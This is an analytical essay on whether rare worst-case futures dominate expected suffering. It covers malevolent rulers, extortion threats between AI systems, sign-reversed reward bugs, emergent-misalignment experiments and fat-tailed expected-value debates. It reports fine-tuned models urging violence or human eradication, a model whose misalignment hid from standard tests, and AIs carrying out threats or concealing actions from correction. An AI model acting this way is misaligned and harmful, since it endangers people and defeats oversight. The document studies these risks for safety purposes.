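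One candidate unit of suffering is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in an experience that a subject can detect. It might work for moderate pain in human volunteers, but it is unclear how to apply it to fish, and even less clear for hardware that doesn't yet exist. Knutsson adds that a device built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might score very high on this measure without seeming to suffer especially badly.

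In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen tries to answer the part of this objection about comparing pleasure with pain, arguing that the two are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. The multiplier requires less, since it compares suffering only with suffering, but it still requires a unit that we can add up across minds and apply to devices unlike any animal. Researchers can ask people to trade duration against severity, such as how many hours of headache they would accept to avoid one hour of kidney stones, but nobody can make that trade for dolorium. People could at least dispute from experience a thousandfold gap between a human's worst hour and an ordinary one, whereas a millionfold gap between a worker and a sugar cube may not have a definite meaning yet.

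Knutsson also stresses that efficiency differs from intensity. Hardware that produces the most pain per joule might run a trillion faint pains rather than one agony, if faint pains take less energy for the same total. Expected suffering depends only on the total, so this would not change the break-even probability, but it would matter to anyone who gives extra moral weight to intensity.

The distinction also weakens the survey evidence. Respondents reported how intense their worst experiences were, not how much energy their brains used. If pain that is ten times as intense requires ten times as much neural activity, it uses roughly ten times the energy and adds nothing to the multiplier. This is plausible, since Gómez-Emilsson bases his case for a long tail partly on the distribution of neural activity in the brain. Without the factor of 13 for intensity, the estimate of 1,300 falls to 100,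 and optimized suffering with a probability of one in a thousand accounts for 2 percent of the total instead of about a fifth.

Finally, Knutsson notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the difficulty of creating the optimized hardware and software, and the resources this would take. He also asks what "optimized" means, since the best design that physics permits may be far better than anything an actual agent is likely to build. If nine-tenths of the resources devoted to optimized suffering went into research and construction, leaving a tenth for running the minds, the effective multiplier would be a tenth as large. For M = 1,000, the break-even probability would then rise from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 100.

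If an agent made enough copies of such a mind, the design cost per copy would shrink to almost nothing, and the agent might not need special hardware if general-purpose computers were already everywhere. The cost of building computers grows with their number, but by-product minds would need them too. Construction costs therefore matter most for small or early efforts. Knutsson adds that hardware for producing pain may be cheaper or easier to create than hardware for producing pleasure, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz remark that pain already seems much easier to bring about on demand than happiness. If that holds for designed minds, agents with hostile aims could reach their goal with less skill and fewer resources than agents with kind aims.

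## How deliberate suffering on a vast scale could arise

Whether the probability of optimized suffering exceeds the break-even point depends on how such suffering could arise. Researchers mostly discuss four routes: cruel people gaining lasting power, punishment of enemies and wrongdoers, threats that AI systems carry out against each other, and an AI that ends up with the reverse of its intended goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks any given agent is unlikely to want suffering, but finds precedents for most of these routes. A route adds much to the tail only if it produces suffering efficiently and uses a large share of a civilization's resources.

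### Cruel people in power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines leaders with strong "Dark Tetrad" traits, which are Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had them. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hangings of the men who had plotted against him in 1944, and watched it repeatedly.

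Death or rivals have ended the rule of every such leader so far. Althaus and Baumann worry about a dictator who has advanced AI that obeys orders and who avoids death through mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into software. Such a ruler could control Earth and eventually much of the universe, with nobody left to stop the cruelty.

Cruel people may be more common among rulers than in the general population, because narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred has very high levels of these traits and that such people are ten times as likely as others to become rulers. About 9 percent of rulers would then have them. The most dangerous of these people also have good self-control, so they avoid prison and psychiatrists and can appear selfless. A permanent, expanding tyranny would raise every factor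 of future suffering at once.

The evidence that the traits cause the harm is weaker. Historians may look harder for signs of malice in leaders who killed millions, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the killing better. Althaus and Baumann grant both points but argue that personality matters at least in autocracies, where some leaders, such as Gorbachev, used great power fairly well. A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, emphasizes ideology more and names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. The two explanations overlap, since people with dark traits are more drawn to violent extremism, and *What is malevolence?* stresses that these traits are compatible with moral convictions.

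It is doubtful that a sadist would want optimized suffering. Hitler's personal cruelty focused on particular men whose deaths he could watch. A ruler with that taste might be content with a few thousand victims, or a few billion, and use the rest of a galaxy's resources for other things. The smaller the share of resources that goes to cruelty, the higher its break-even probability. Sadism therefore adds much to the expected suffering from worst-case outcomes only if the sadist's appetite grows with the resources available. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* treats the strength of sadism relative to other preferences as a separate factor from agents' ability to gain and keep control of the future.

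### Punishing enemies and wrongdoers

Many more people want the guilty to suffer than want suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that people commonly think those who break basic moral rules deserve more pain than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Hostility toward outsiders strengthens this attitude, and rulers can use harsh punishments to display their power. Because such attitudes appear throughout history, the Center expects them to persist unless people argue against them.

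The number of victims depends on who counts as guilty. A court punishes individuals, but the fanatical movements described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* divided humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and "them" can be most of the population. Digital minds would remove other limits on punishment. A prisoner who is software need not die, and a jailer could copy the prisoner or run the sentence at high speed.

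Suppose a tenth of all minds in a civilization are workers who suffer as a by-product of their work, and a regime makes one mind in a million suffer 1,000 times as badly as a worker does. The punishment causes a hundredth as much suffering as the work. To match the work's total, the regime would have to punish one mind in 10,000 this way. Most countries today imprison a larger share of their people, so the outcome depends more on how cruel punishments become than on how many people receive them.

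Retribution produces intense suffering but, like hatred, it needs particular victims, so it would not produce the most suffering per unit of energy. A belief that punishment should fit the crime makes extreme outcomes from retribution less likely, while a belief that some crimes deserve endless punishment makes them more likely.

### Threats between AI systems

A threat can lead to extreme suffering even if nobody enjoys inflicting it. In *S-risks*, a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Max Daniel retells a *Black Mirror* episode in which a technician needs a copied human mind, Greta, to run a smart home. His only aim is to make her obey, so when she refuses, he speeds up her time, and she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

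Large-scale threats would involve AI systems that control many resources and have different goals. For example, one system might demand 10 units of resources from another and threaten, if refused, to do something the target strongly opposes, such as creating minds that suffer.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | +10 | −10 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
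| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −2 | −50 |

If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 units by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. A target that knows this will ignore the threat. The threatener can avoid this by committing itself in advance, for instance by handing the decision to a program it cannot stop. A target that believes in the commitment would rather lose 10 units than 50, so it gives in, and no one suffers.

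A threat can end in punishment when the threatener is unsure how the target will respond. If the chance of refusal is p, committing to the threat gains the threatener 10 × (1 − p) − 2 × p on average, which is positive whenever p is below five-sixths. So a rational threatener would commit itself even if it expected refusal four times out of five, and each refusal would trigger the punishment. Both sides would then be worse off than if the target had handed over a single unit, the threatener by 3 units and the target by 49.

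A rational target may refuse for two reasons. It may suspect a bluff, because it does not know how much carrying out the threat would harm the threatener. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this uncertainty, and the hidden harms include damage to reputation and the reactions of third parties. Or the target may have committed itself never to give in, hoping to discourage extortion, while the threatener was making its own commitment. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls this miscoordination and lists it as one of three ways rational agents end up in conflicts they would all rather avoid. (AGIs are AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level.) The other two are private information that the agents won't or can't reveal, and the inability to make a binding promise of peace.

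Without uncertainty, nobody carries out a threat in this example. If the threatener knows that the target will refuse, it doesn't bother, and if it knows that the target will pay, it never has to act. Advanced AI systems might remove much of the uncertainty by letting each other inspect copies of themselves. Clifton gives reasons why they might fail to:

- Building more transparent systems takes time, which an AI in a race for power may not have.
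- The ability to start a destructive conflict may come before the ability to prevent one.
- A civilization's willingness to fight may be too complicated for anyone else to verify.

Transparency doesn't fully prevent clashing commitments either, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. More credible promises could even make things worse by encouraging agents to issue more threats.

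Of the four routes, threats give an agent without any taste for cruelty the clearest reason to make suffering efficient. A threatener wants the most harm, as the target sees it, for the least cost. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines extortion of an AI that has learned human preferences, where the threat might be whatever violates those preferences most effectively. (His surrogate goals are a proposed remedy that would redirect threats toward something harmless.)

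A threatener must also threaten greater harm if the target doubts the threat will be carried out. If the target sees only a 1 percent chance of that, the harm must exceed 1,000 units to make handing over 10 worthwhile. If the resources needed to carry out the threat rise in proportion, from 2 units to 40, making the threat is worthwhile only when the chance of refusal is below 20 percent. This discourages very large threats, but less so if suffering takes fewer resources to produce.

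Baumann nonetheless thinks it "very unlikely that large-scale threats will materialise". In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* he adds that being able to describe a specific mechanism for catastrophe is not strong evidence that it will happen, since people can also tell detailed stories about World War III. The example supports him, because both sides lose when a threat fails and so have strong reason to look for an alternative. Even so, the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk is the deliberate creation of suffering in conflicts between advanced AI systems, according to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*. Both positions could be right, because "very unlikely" is too vague to show whether Baumann's estimate is above or below the break-even probability.

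A small amount of spite would make matters much worse. In the example, an agent that valued each unit of the target's loss at 5 percent of a unit of its own gain would lose 2 units by carrying out the punishment but get 2.5 units of satisfaction from it, so it would rather harm the target than leave it alone, with or without a demand. Clifton considers pure spite, the desire to minimize whatever the other agent values, quite unlikely. But he warns that training could favor milder forms, because an AI that developers reward for beating its rivals gains as much from hurting them as from doing well itself.

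### A goal with its sign reversed

An AI could also come to seek suffering through a mistake by people who wanted it to reduce suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a "near miss". Most failures to give an AI the right goal would produce an AI indifferent to suffering. But an AI trained to care about suffering already represents it as important, and a small further error might make the AI increase it.

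OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a harmless case in which a bug reversed the goal of a model's training. Researchers were training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone, using people's judgments of which samples were best. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored what people liked least. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, which OpenAI called "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. Everyone was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

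In the forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the writer describes having assumed that futures worse than death would take something like a "negative miracle" before coming across OpenAI's account of a bug that reversed one sign. The bug undermines the idea that an AI could come to seek the worst outcome only by an absurd coincidence. Raters had already told the system what they considered worst, so reversing the sign was enough to make it seek that.

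The reversed sign in the 2019 model is weaker evidence about catastrophe. Such an error shows up in the first few outputs anyone reads, and that model could only write text. To cause an enormous disaster, the error would have to enter a system that people could no longer correct, or one that could hide what it was doing until they could no longer correct it.

Whether a reversed goal produces optimized suffering depends on what the original goal measured. An AI meant to raise the average welfare of living people would, if reversed, make about eight billion people miserable and have no reason to create more people. An AI meant to maximize the total welfare of all minds would fill its territory with suffering minds and make each suffer as much as possible for the energy it used. It would also devote nearly all its resources to this, rather than the 1 percent assumed in the earlier break-even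 example. With all resources and a thousandfold gap in efficiency, the break-even probability falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and with a millionfold gap, to 1 in 20 million. Reversal could therefore matter for expected suffering at a far lower probability than sadism or revenge.

Progress in giving AI systems good goals makes indifferent AIs less likely, but the Center warns that partial progress could raise the chance of a near miss, because human values can be reversed only in an AI that at least partly represents them.

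### Models that voice malicious aims

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect hostile aims to be rare because the range of possible aims is vast. This argument is weaker if training tends to produce a few ready-made characters, some of them malicious. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that training sometimes does this.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

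*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. So the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than its flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of malicious answers as 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

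Narrow training in many other subjects has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and got broad misalignment each time. After training on bad car advice, the model's ideas for making money included robbing a bank. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer but no example to copy. They concluded that a malicious character may be "easy to specify" because the model already represents one.

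Several results support that explanation. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave well again. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns in four other models and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked the relevant part of one model's activity during fine-tuning, and the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the test does not cleanly separate broad misalignment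 from narrow learning.

Training can therefore produce malice much more easily than a count of possible goals would suggest, because human writing is full of villains. This raises the probability of hostile AI, but it is weaker evidence for optimized suffering. Villains in stories want power, money or revenge, and an AI that imitated one would presumably be cruel in the ways people are. The experiments also mostly measure what models write in reply to questions. A model that recommends eradicating humanity in one answer out of ten may have no lasting aim to do so.

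Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the effect while the model still learned at least 90 percent of the task. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured the rise in harmful behavior as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. Hostility to humans, which they scored separately, ranged from 0 to 0.46.

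These scores come from AI judges and a single training run for each combination. The model with the highest average also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. The two newest models had the lowest averages, but one of them may have scored low because the training method left one component unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers.

Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misaligned behavior with 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common fixes can hide it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 percent when they asked it to format its answers like computer code. A developer who ran only the standard test would have judged the model safe,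 and every copy would have had the same hidden flaw.

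## When the average does not exist

Climate economists have argued about whether the worst outcomes can dominate a calculation of expected harm. Their dispute concerns a distribution whose spread nobody knows. Anyone who models future suffering as lognormal without knowing σ has the same problem.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how uncertainty about extreme warming should affect what a society pays to avoid it. From 22 studies he estimated a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After allowing for the gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates",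 and his theorem is about what follows when no better estimates are available.

Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and let Y be the natural logarithm of C. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution with a known average, but economists must estimate its standard deviation s from n observations. However many observations they have, there is some chance that the true s is much larger than their estimate. Averaging the normal distribution over all the values s might take gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle. In the tails, however, its density falls only as a power of the distance, |Y|^−(n+k), where k represents what the economists knew before they saw any data.

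The second ingredient is the value of extra consumption to people who have little. Under a standard utility function, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman uses η = 2, so someone living on a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as someone does now. The expected value of an extra future unit is the average of e^(−ηY). If Y is normally distributed, that average is finite because the tail of the bell curve falls faster than the exponential grows. If Y follows a t-distribution, the tail falls more slowly than the exponential grows, so the average is infinite for any n.

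Taken literally, this means that people today should make any sacrifice to secure a little more consumption later. Weitzman does not accept that, so he assumes a minimum level of consumption below which civilization dies. Any minimum above zero makes the justified sacrifice finite. The dismal theorem is that this sacrifice grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

The floor depends on how much consumption a society would give up to lower its risk of extinction, and nobody has a good estimate of that. In Weitzman's example, the floor is about a thousandth of today's consumption, which implies that a society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended life. That share would be 33 percent if the floor were a hundredth, and 98 percent if it were a ten-thousandth.

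### Nordhaus and Dietz

The economist William Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under conditions that often fail. He set out these conditions more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, because such a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit Earth. The other is that the tail is thick enough, meaning that the probability of disasters falls too slowly as they get worse to offset the growing loss of utility. To test this, he collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at ten-year periods in which output fell by at least 15 percent. The tail index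 was about 4.2 for all of these disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Both are above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman assumed, so the average stays finite, though the second estimate is only about 0.4 above 2 and has an error of 0.75.

Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 climate studies, which gives the weakest studies as much weight as the strongest. In Nordhaus's example, one group of 10 observations and another of 10,000 measure the same quantity. Averaging their upper limits gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12°C, a limit that would remove the infinity.

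Weitzman had already granted that a limit removes the infinity, but he objected that the large number left in its place depends on a limit that nobody understands. He replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in 2011 he wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

Nordhaus distinguishes two kinds of tail dominance, which resolves some of this disagreement. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 meters from a fault, which is enough for the worst earthquake in a century. Planners then consider the worst in a thousand years, in ten thousand, and so on. If the safe distance grows but approaches a limit, the tail is weakly dominant. If it grows without limit, to 200 meters, 400 meters, a kilometer and beyond, the tail is strongly dominant and no best policy exists. Baumann's hypothesis about future suffering requires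 only weak dominance, so Nordhaus's case against strong dominance does not undermine it.

His remark that the theorem does not include policies matters more here. If some asteroids were too big for anyone to deflect, the expected loss from asteroids could be infinite, but those asteroids would still not affect what we should do.

Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability?*, tested the question in a computer model that links the economy to the climate, using fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and the economic cost of warming. His estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tail, but under some plausible assumptions they also depended on how much less people care about the future than about the present. This is weak dominance, which contradicts the suggestion that the tail makes all other disputes irrelevant.

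### From consumption to suffering

For suffering, the infinite average arises without a utility function, because the lognormal model already makes suffering the exponential of a normally distributed variable. If forecasters have to estimate σ from data, the logarithm of suffering follows a t-distribution, and expected suffering is infinite for the same reason as before.

How seriously to take this result depends on where in the tail the calculation starts to diverge. With 30 observations, a modest spread and η = 2, the calculation for consumption starts to diverge only when people live on less than about a three-millionth of what they have today. Everyone would have starved long before that, so Nordhaus is right to distrust the result.

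Suppose forecasters had 30 observations of future suffering and estimated σ at 2. The contributions to the average would shrink as suffering rose to about 10¹¹ times the median, then grow again and pass their earlier peak at around 10²⁰ times the median. Suffering on that scale may be possible. If the median future stays around one star, a civilization that settled all of the 10²² stars that Forethought thinks are accessible could reach it through population alone. Nobody has even one observation of how much suffering a civilization ends up producing, and with less evidence the tail is thicker and the contributions start growing again at lower levels of suffering.

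### The Pasadena game

The Oxford philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the value of the future, counting good and bad together, may have no average, not even an infinite one, which would still be positive or negative.

His first example is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented in 2004. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. The possible results are therefore +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series

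1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The running total approaches 0.69 if we add the terms in this order. If we instead add one gain and then two losses each time, the total of the same terms approaches 0.35, and we can make it approach any number by choosing a suitable order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

The Cauchy distribution has the same defect. Its density is

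p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)),

a hump that is symmetric around 0, so its average looks as if it should be 0. The gains taken alone have an infinite average, however, and so do the losses, and infinity minus infinity has no value. Nor would repeated trials help, because the average of a million draws is spread out exactly as widely as a single draw.

Any gamble with some chance of such a game, however small, has no expected value either. So if there is any chance that somebody will one day play the Pasadena game with lives as the stakes, the whole future has no expected value. Wilkinson doubts this first argument, because people may know that nobody will ever play that game. Giving zero probability to a possible outcome seems overconfident, but it is less obviously overconfident to give zero probability to a particular distribution over infinitely many outcomes.

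### Isolated clusters of life

Wilkinson puts more weight on a model of the distant future, beyond the point where we can make specific predictions. Life then exists in separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters become unable to affect each other, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and he assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying. The total value is the number of years lived by each cluster, added together and multiplied by the value of an average cluster-year, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

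When the two rates are equal, life eventually dies out, but the number of cluster-years has a tail index of one half, which makes its average infinite. The index for interstate wars is almost the same. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the value of the future has no average. Wilkinson's Aquila game is a simpler distribution with the same tails.

The argument doesn't require the founding and death rates to be exactly equal, which would be a strange coincidence. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by d per year, a cluster and its descendants exist for a combined average of 1/d cluster-years. For d = 0.001 that is 1,000, and for d = 0.000001 it is a million. If a forecaster thinks every value of d from 0 to 0.001 is equally likely, the average over all of them is infinite, because the tiny values of d contribute so much. As in Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about a parameter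 is enough to make the average infinite.

Wilkinson answers several objections in much the same way. Some disaster might strike all clusters at once, but physics might also rule that out, and a chance that it does is enough for the argument. Good futures may be more likely than bad ones, but even if the tails are lopsided, each one's contribution to the average is still infinite.

### Repairs

If no action had an expected value, anyone who ranks actions by expected value alone could never call one action better than another. Saving a child would not rank above doing nothing, and choosing one breakfast cereal would not even rank equal to choosing another that led to an identical future.

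Wilkinson considers several ways out. A person could be averse to risk in a way that shrinks the weight of extreme outcomes, which restores an average but gives up on counting every life equally in risky choices. He would rather keep risk neutrality, so he tests extensions of expected value:

- *Relative expectation* compares two options by matching the median outcome of one with the median of the other, the best with the best, and so on, and averaging the differences. This settles the cases of the child and the cereals. It gives no answer when an action changes the probability that humanity survives to play the game at all.
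- *Weak expectation* uses the figure that the average of many repeated plays would settle on. The Aquila game never settles, so this fails in every case.
- *Invariant value* cuts the same small fraction off both ends of the distribution, averages what remains, and lets the fraction shrink toward zero. The Aquila game then gets a value of 0.

Combining the first and the last handles all of Wilkinson's test cases, including actions that change the present, the odds of survival and the quality of the future at the same time. But under the combined method, adding the same side gamble to two options can reverse their ranking. The method also depends on the choice to cut both ends at the same speed, which Wilkinson defends as the only choice that values every symmetric gamble at its midpoint.

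The repaired theory also implies that, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson finds this surprising but expects any risk-neutral theory to have the same implication. He concludes that this model of the future does not defeat impartial, additive, risk-neutral ethics, but allows that a worse-behaved model could.

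Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces the average with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that when people are uncertain enough about the value of everything outside their control, rejecting only dominated options gives most of the same sensible advice as expected value and avoids most of its paradoxes.

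### Suffering alone and good minus bad

Wilkinson's problem cannot arise for expected suffering, because an amount of suffering is never negative, and the average of a quantity that can't go below zero is always either a finite number or infinity. For example, if we remove the minus signs from the Pasadena game, the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to infinity in any order.

The average of good minus bad is undefined only if expected good and expected bad are both infinite. If expected happiness is finite and expected suffering is infinite, the total is minus infinity. So people who care only about suffering avoid Wilkinson's difficulty but still face Weitzman's, with no gains on the other side to cancel the tail. Cutting off both ends of the distribution, then cutting off less and less, gave the Aquila game a value of 0, but here it gives infinite expected suffering.

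If average suffering is infinite, the tail dominates as strongly as possible. Futures below any given level of suffering contribute only a finite amount to the average, so the worst millionth of futures outweighs all the others combined, and so does the worst trillionth. The tail's share of expected suffering is then undefined, but if suffering has a limit, the share approaches 100 percent as that limit rises.

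Some actions can still be compared when the average is infinite. Halving the probability of a catastrophe with infinite expected suffering is better than cutting it by a third, because it lowers the chance of every severe level of suffering by more. It is harder to compare actions that reduce the risk of different catastrophes that each have an infinite average. The answer may depend on which catastrophe is more likely to cause suffering trillions of times greater than anything people have observed.

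### Uncertainty about the limit

If physics caps total suffering, the average must be finite. Wilkinson agrees that endless growth may be impossible, but says nobody knows that it is. For instance, cosmologists have not ruled out that new universes could be created.

Suppose suffering has a tail index of one half, so that its average grows with the square root of whatever cap physics places on it. A forecaster is 99 percent sure that the cap is 10³⁰ units and gives a 1 percent chance to a cap of 10⁴⁰. The square roots are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰, so the unlikely cap contributes about 1,000 times as much to expected suffering as the likely one, and the forecaster's best guess about the cap hardly affects the result.

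The overall average can still be finite. Each hundredfold rise in the cap multiplies the average by ten, so it is enough for the forecaster's probability to fall by more than a factor of ten with each such rise. Whether it does depends on how fast confidence should fade at scales where we have no evidence. Wilkinson's argument requires it to keep fading slowly at every scale, or requires some probability that no cap exists. His own doubt about the Pasadena game applies here too. It would be overconfident to rule out any particular amount of suffering, but a person can allow for every amount and still have probabilities that fall fast enough.

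The case for an infinite average is weak. But if the tail index is below 1, expected suffering still depends heavily on the maximum possible suffering, which is unknown.

### Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the tail share

Uncertainty has thickened the tail in every example so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Weitzman in arguing that suspecting a heavy tail is enough to produce one in expectation. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 percent probability to future suffering being lognormal with σ = 2, and 10 percent to it being lognormal with the same median and σ = 5. The worst 1 percent of outcomes then account for 99.97 percent of expected suffering, compared with 37 percent if σ is certain to be 2. Capping suffering at a million times the median lowers the average about fortyfold, but the worst 1 percent still account for about 99 percent of it.

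In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann mentions the opposite possibility, that uncertainty smooths out expected value, but leaves the question open. The idea comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's comparison of two projects. Max Daniel objected that uncertainty can also make the difference between projects larger. If one project certainly helps 1,000 beings and another helps either 1,000 or 10⁵⁰, the second is far better in expectation. The Center replies that this holds only if the first project has no chance of helping 10⁵⁰ as well.

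Both sides can be right, because one describes outcomes and the other compares options, or world states. Suppose there are 100 equally likely world states. There is a 90 percent chance that all of them lead to 1 unit of suffering, and a 10 percent chance that one leads to 100,000 units and the rest to 1. The worst 1 percent of outcomes then account for 99 percent of expected suffering, as Moorhouse and MacAskill would predict.

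The share of expected suffering held by the worst 1 percent of world states depends on how well forecasters can identify the dangerous state. If they know which one it is, that state has an expected suffering of about 10,000 units and every other state has 1 unit, so the worst 1 percent of states also hold 99 percent. If they have no idea, every state has the same expected suffering, about 101 units, and the worst 1 percent hold 1 percent. If they can narrow it down to ten states, those ten hold 99 percent, and the worst 1 percent hold about 10 percent.

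In all three cases the forecasters are equally unsure whether a catastrophe is possible. They differ only in how well they can recognize the events that would lead to one. Research on specific scenarios could improve that ability, which would raise the tail share across world states without changing expected suffering.

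## Pascal's mugging and the charge of fanaticism

If the distribution of future suffering has a heavy enough tail, most expected suffering comes from futures that almost certainly won't happen. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to act on such a total, even if the arithmetic is right. They call doing so fanaticism, and their standard example is Pascal's mugging.

### The mugger's threat

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if refused. He gave the number in a notation that expresses extremely large numbers in a few symbols. Even a far smaller number in the same notation is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good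 bet because the possible reward is infinite.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave another version of *Pascal's mugging* with numbers that are easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 10¹⁸ happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that the mugger can and will do this. His expected return is 100 happy days for giving up one, so he hands over the wallet.

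Suppose the mugger instead threatens to cause 10¹⁸ days of suffering unless Pascal pays. Refusing adds 100 days to expected suffering, while paying adds one. Someone who wanted only to minimize expected suffering would pay, and would pay again if the mugger returned the next night with the same threat.

The obvious reply is that a bigger threat is less believable. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much. If the probability always fell faster than the threat grew, no threat would be worth taking seriously, but Yudkowsky argues that it may not. Under one common way of assigning probabilities, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Changing "10^100 people" to "10^1000 people" adds one character, or about eight bits, so the probability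 falls by a factor of 256 while the number of victims grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰⁰.

Paying might also trigger the suffering and refusing might prevent it, but this offsets the threat only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If refusing raised the probability of the suffering by only one in 10¹⁷ compared with paying, it would still add ten days to the expected total. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that such a difference could arise because people keep their word somewhat more often than chance.

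Yudkowsky would not pay the mugger, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality. He worried more about an AI that did the calculation literally, because a threat that a philosopher made as a joke could then outweigh every other consideration in its decisions.

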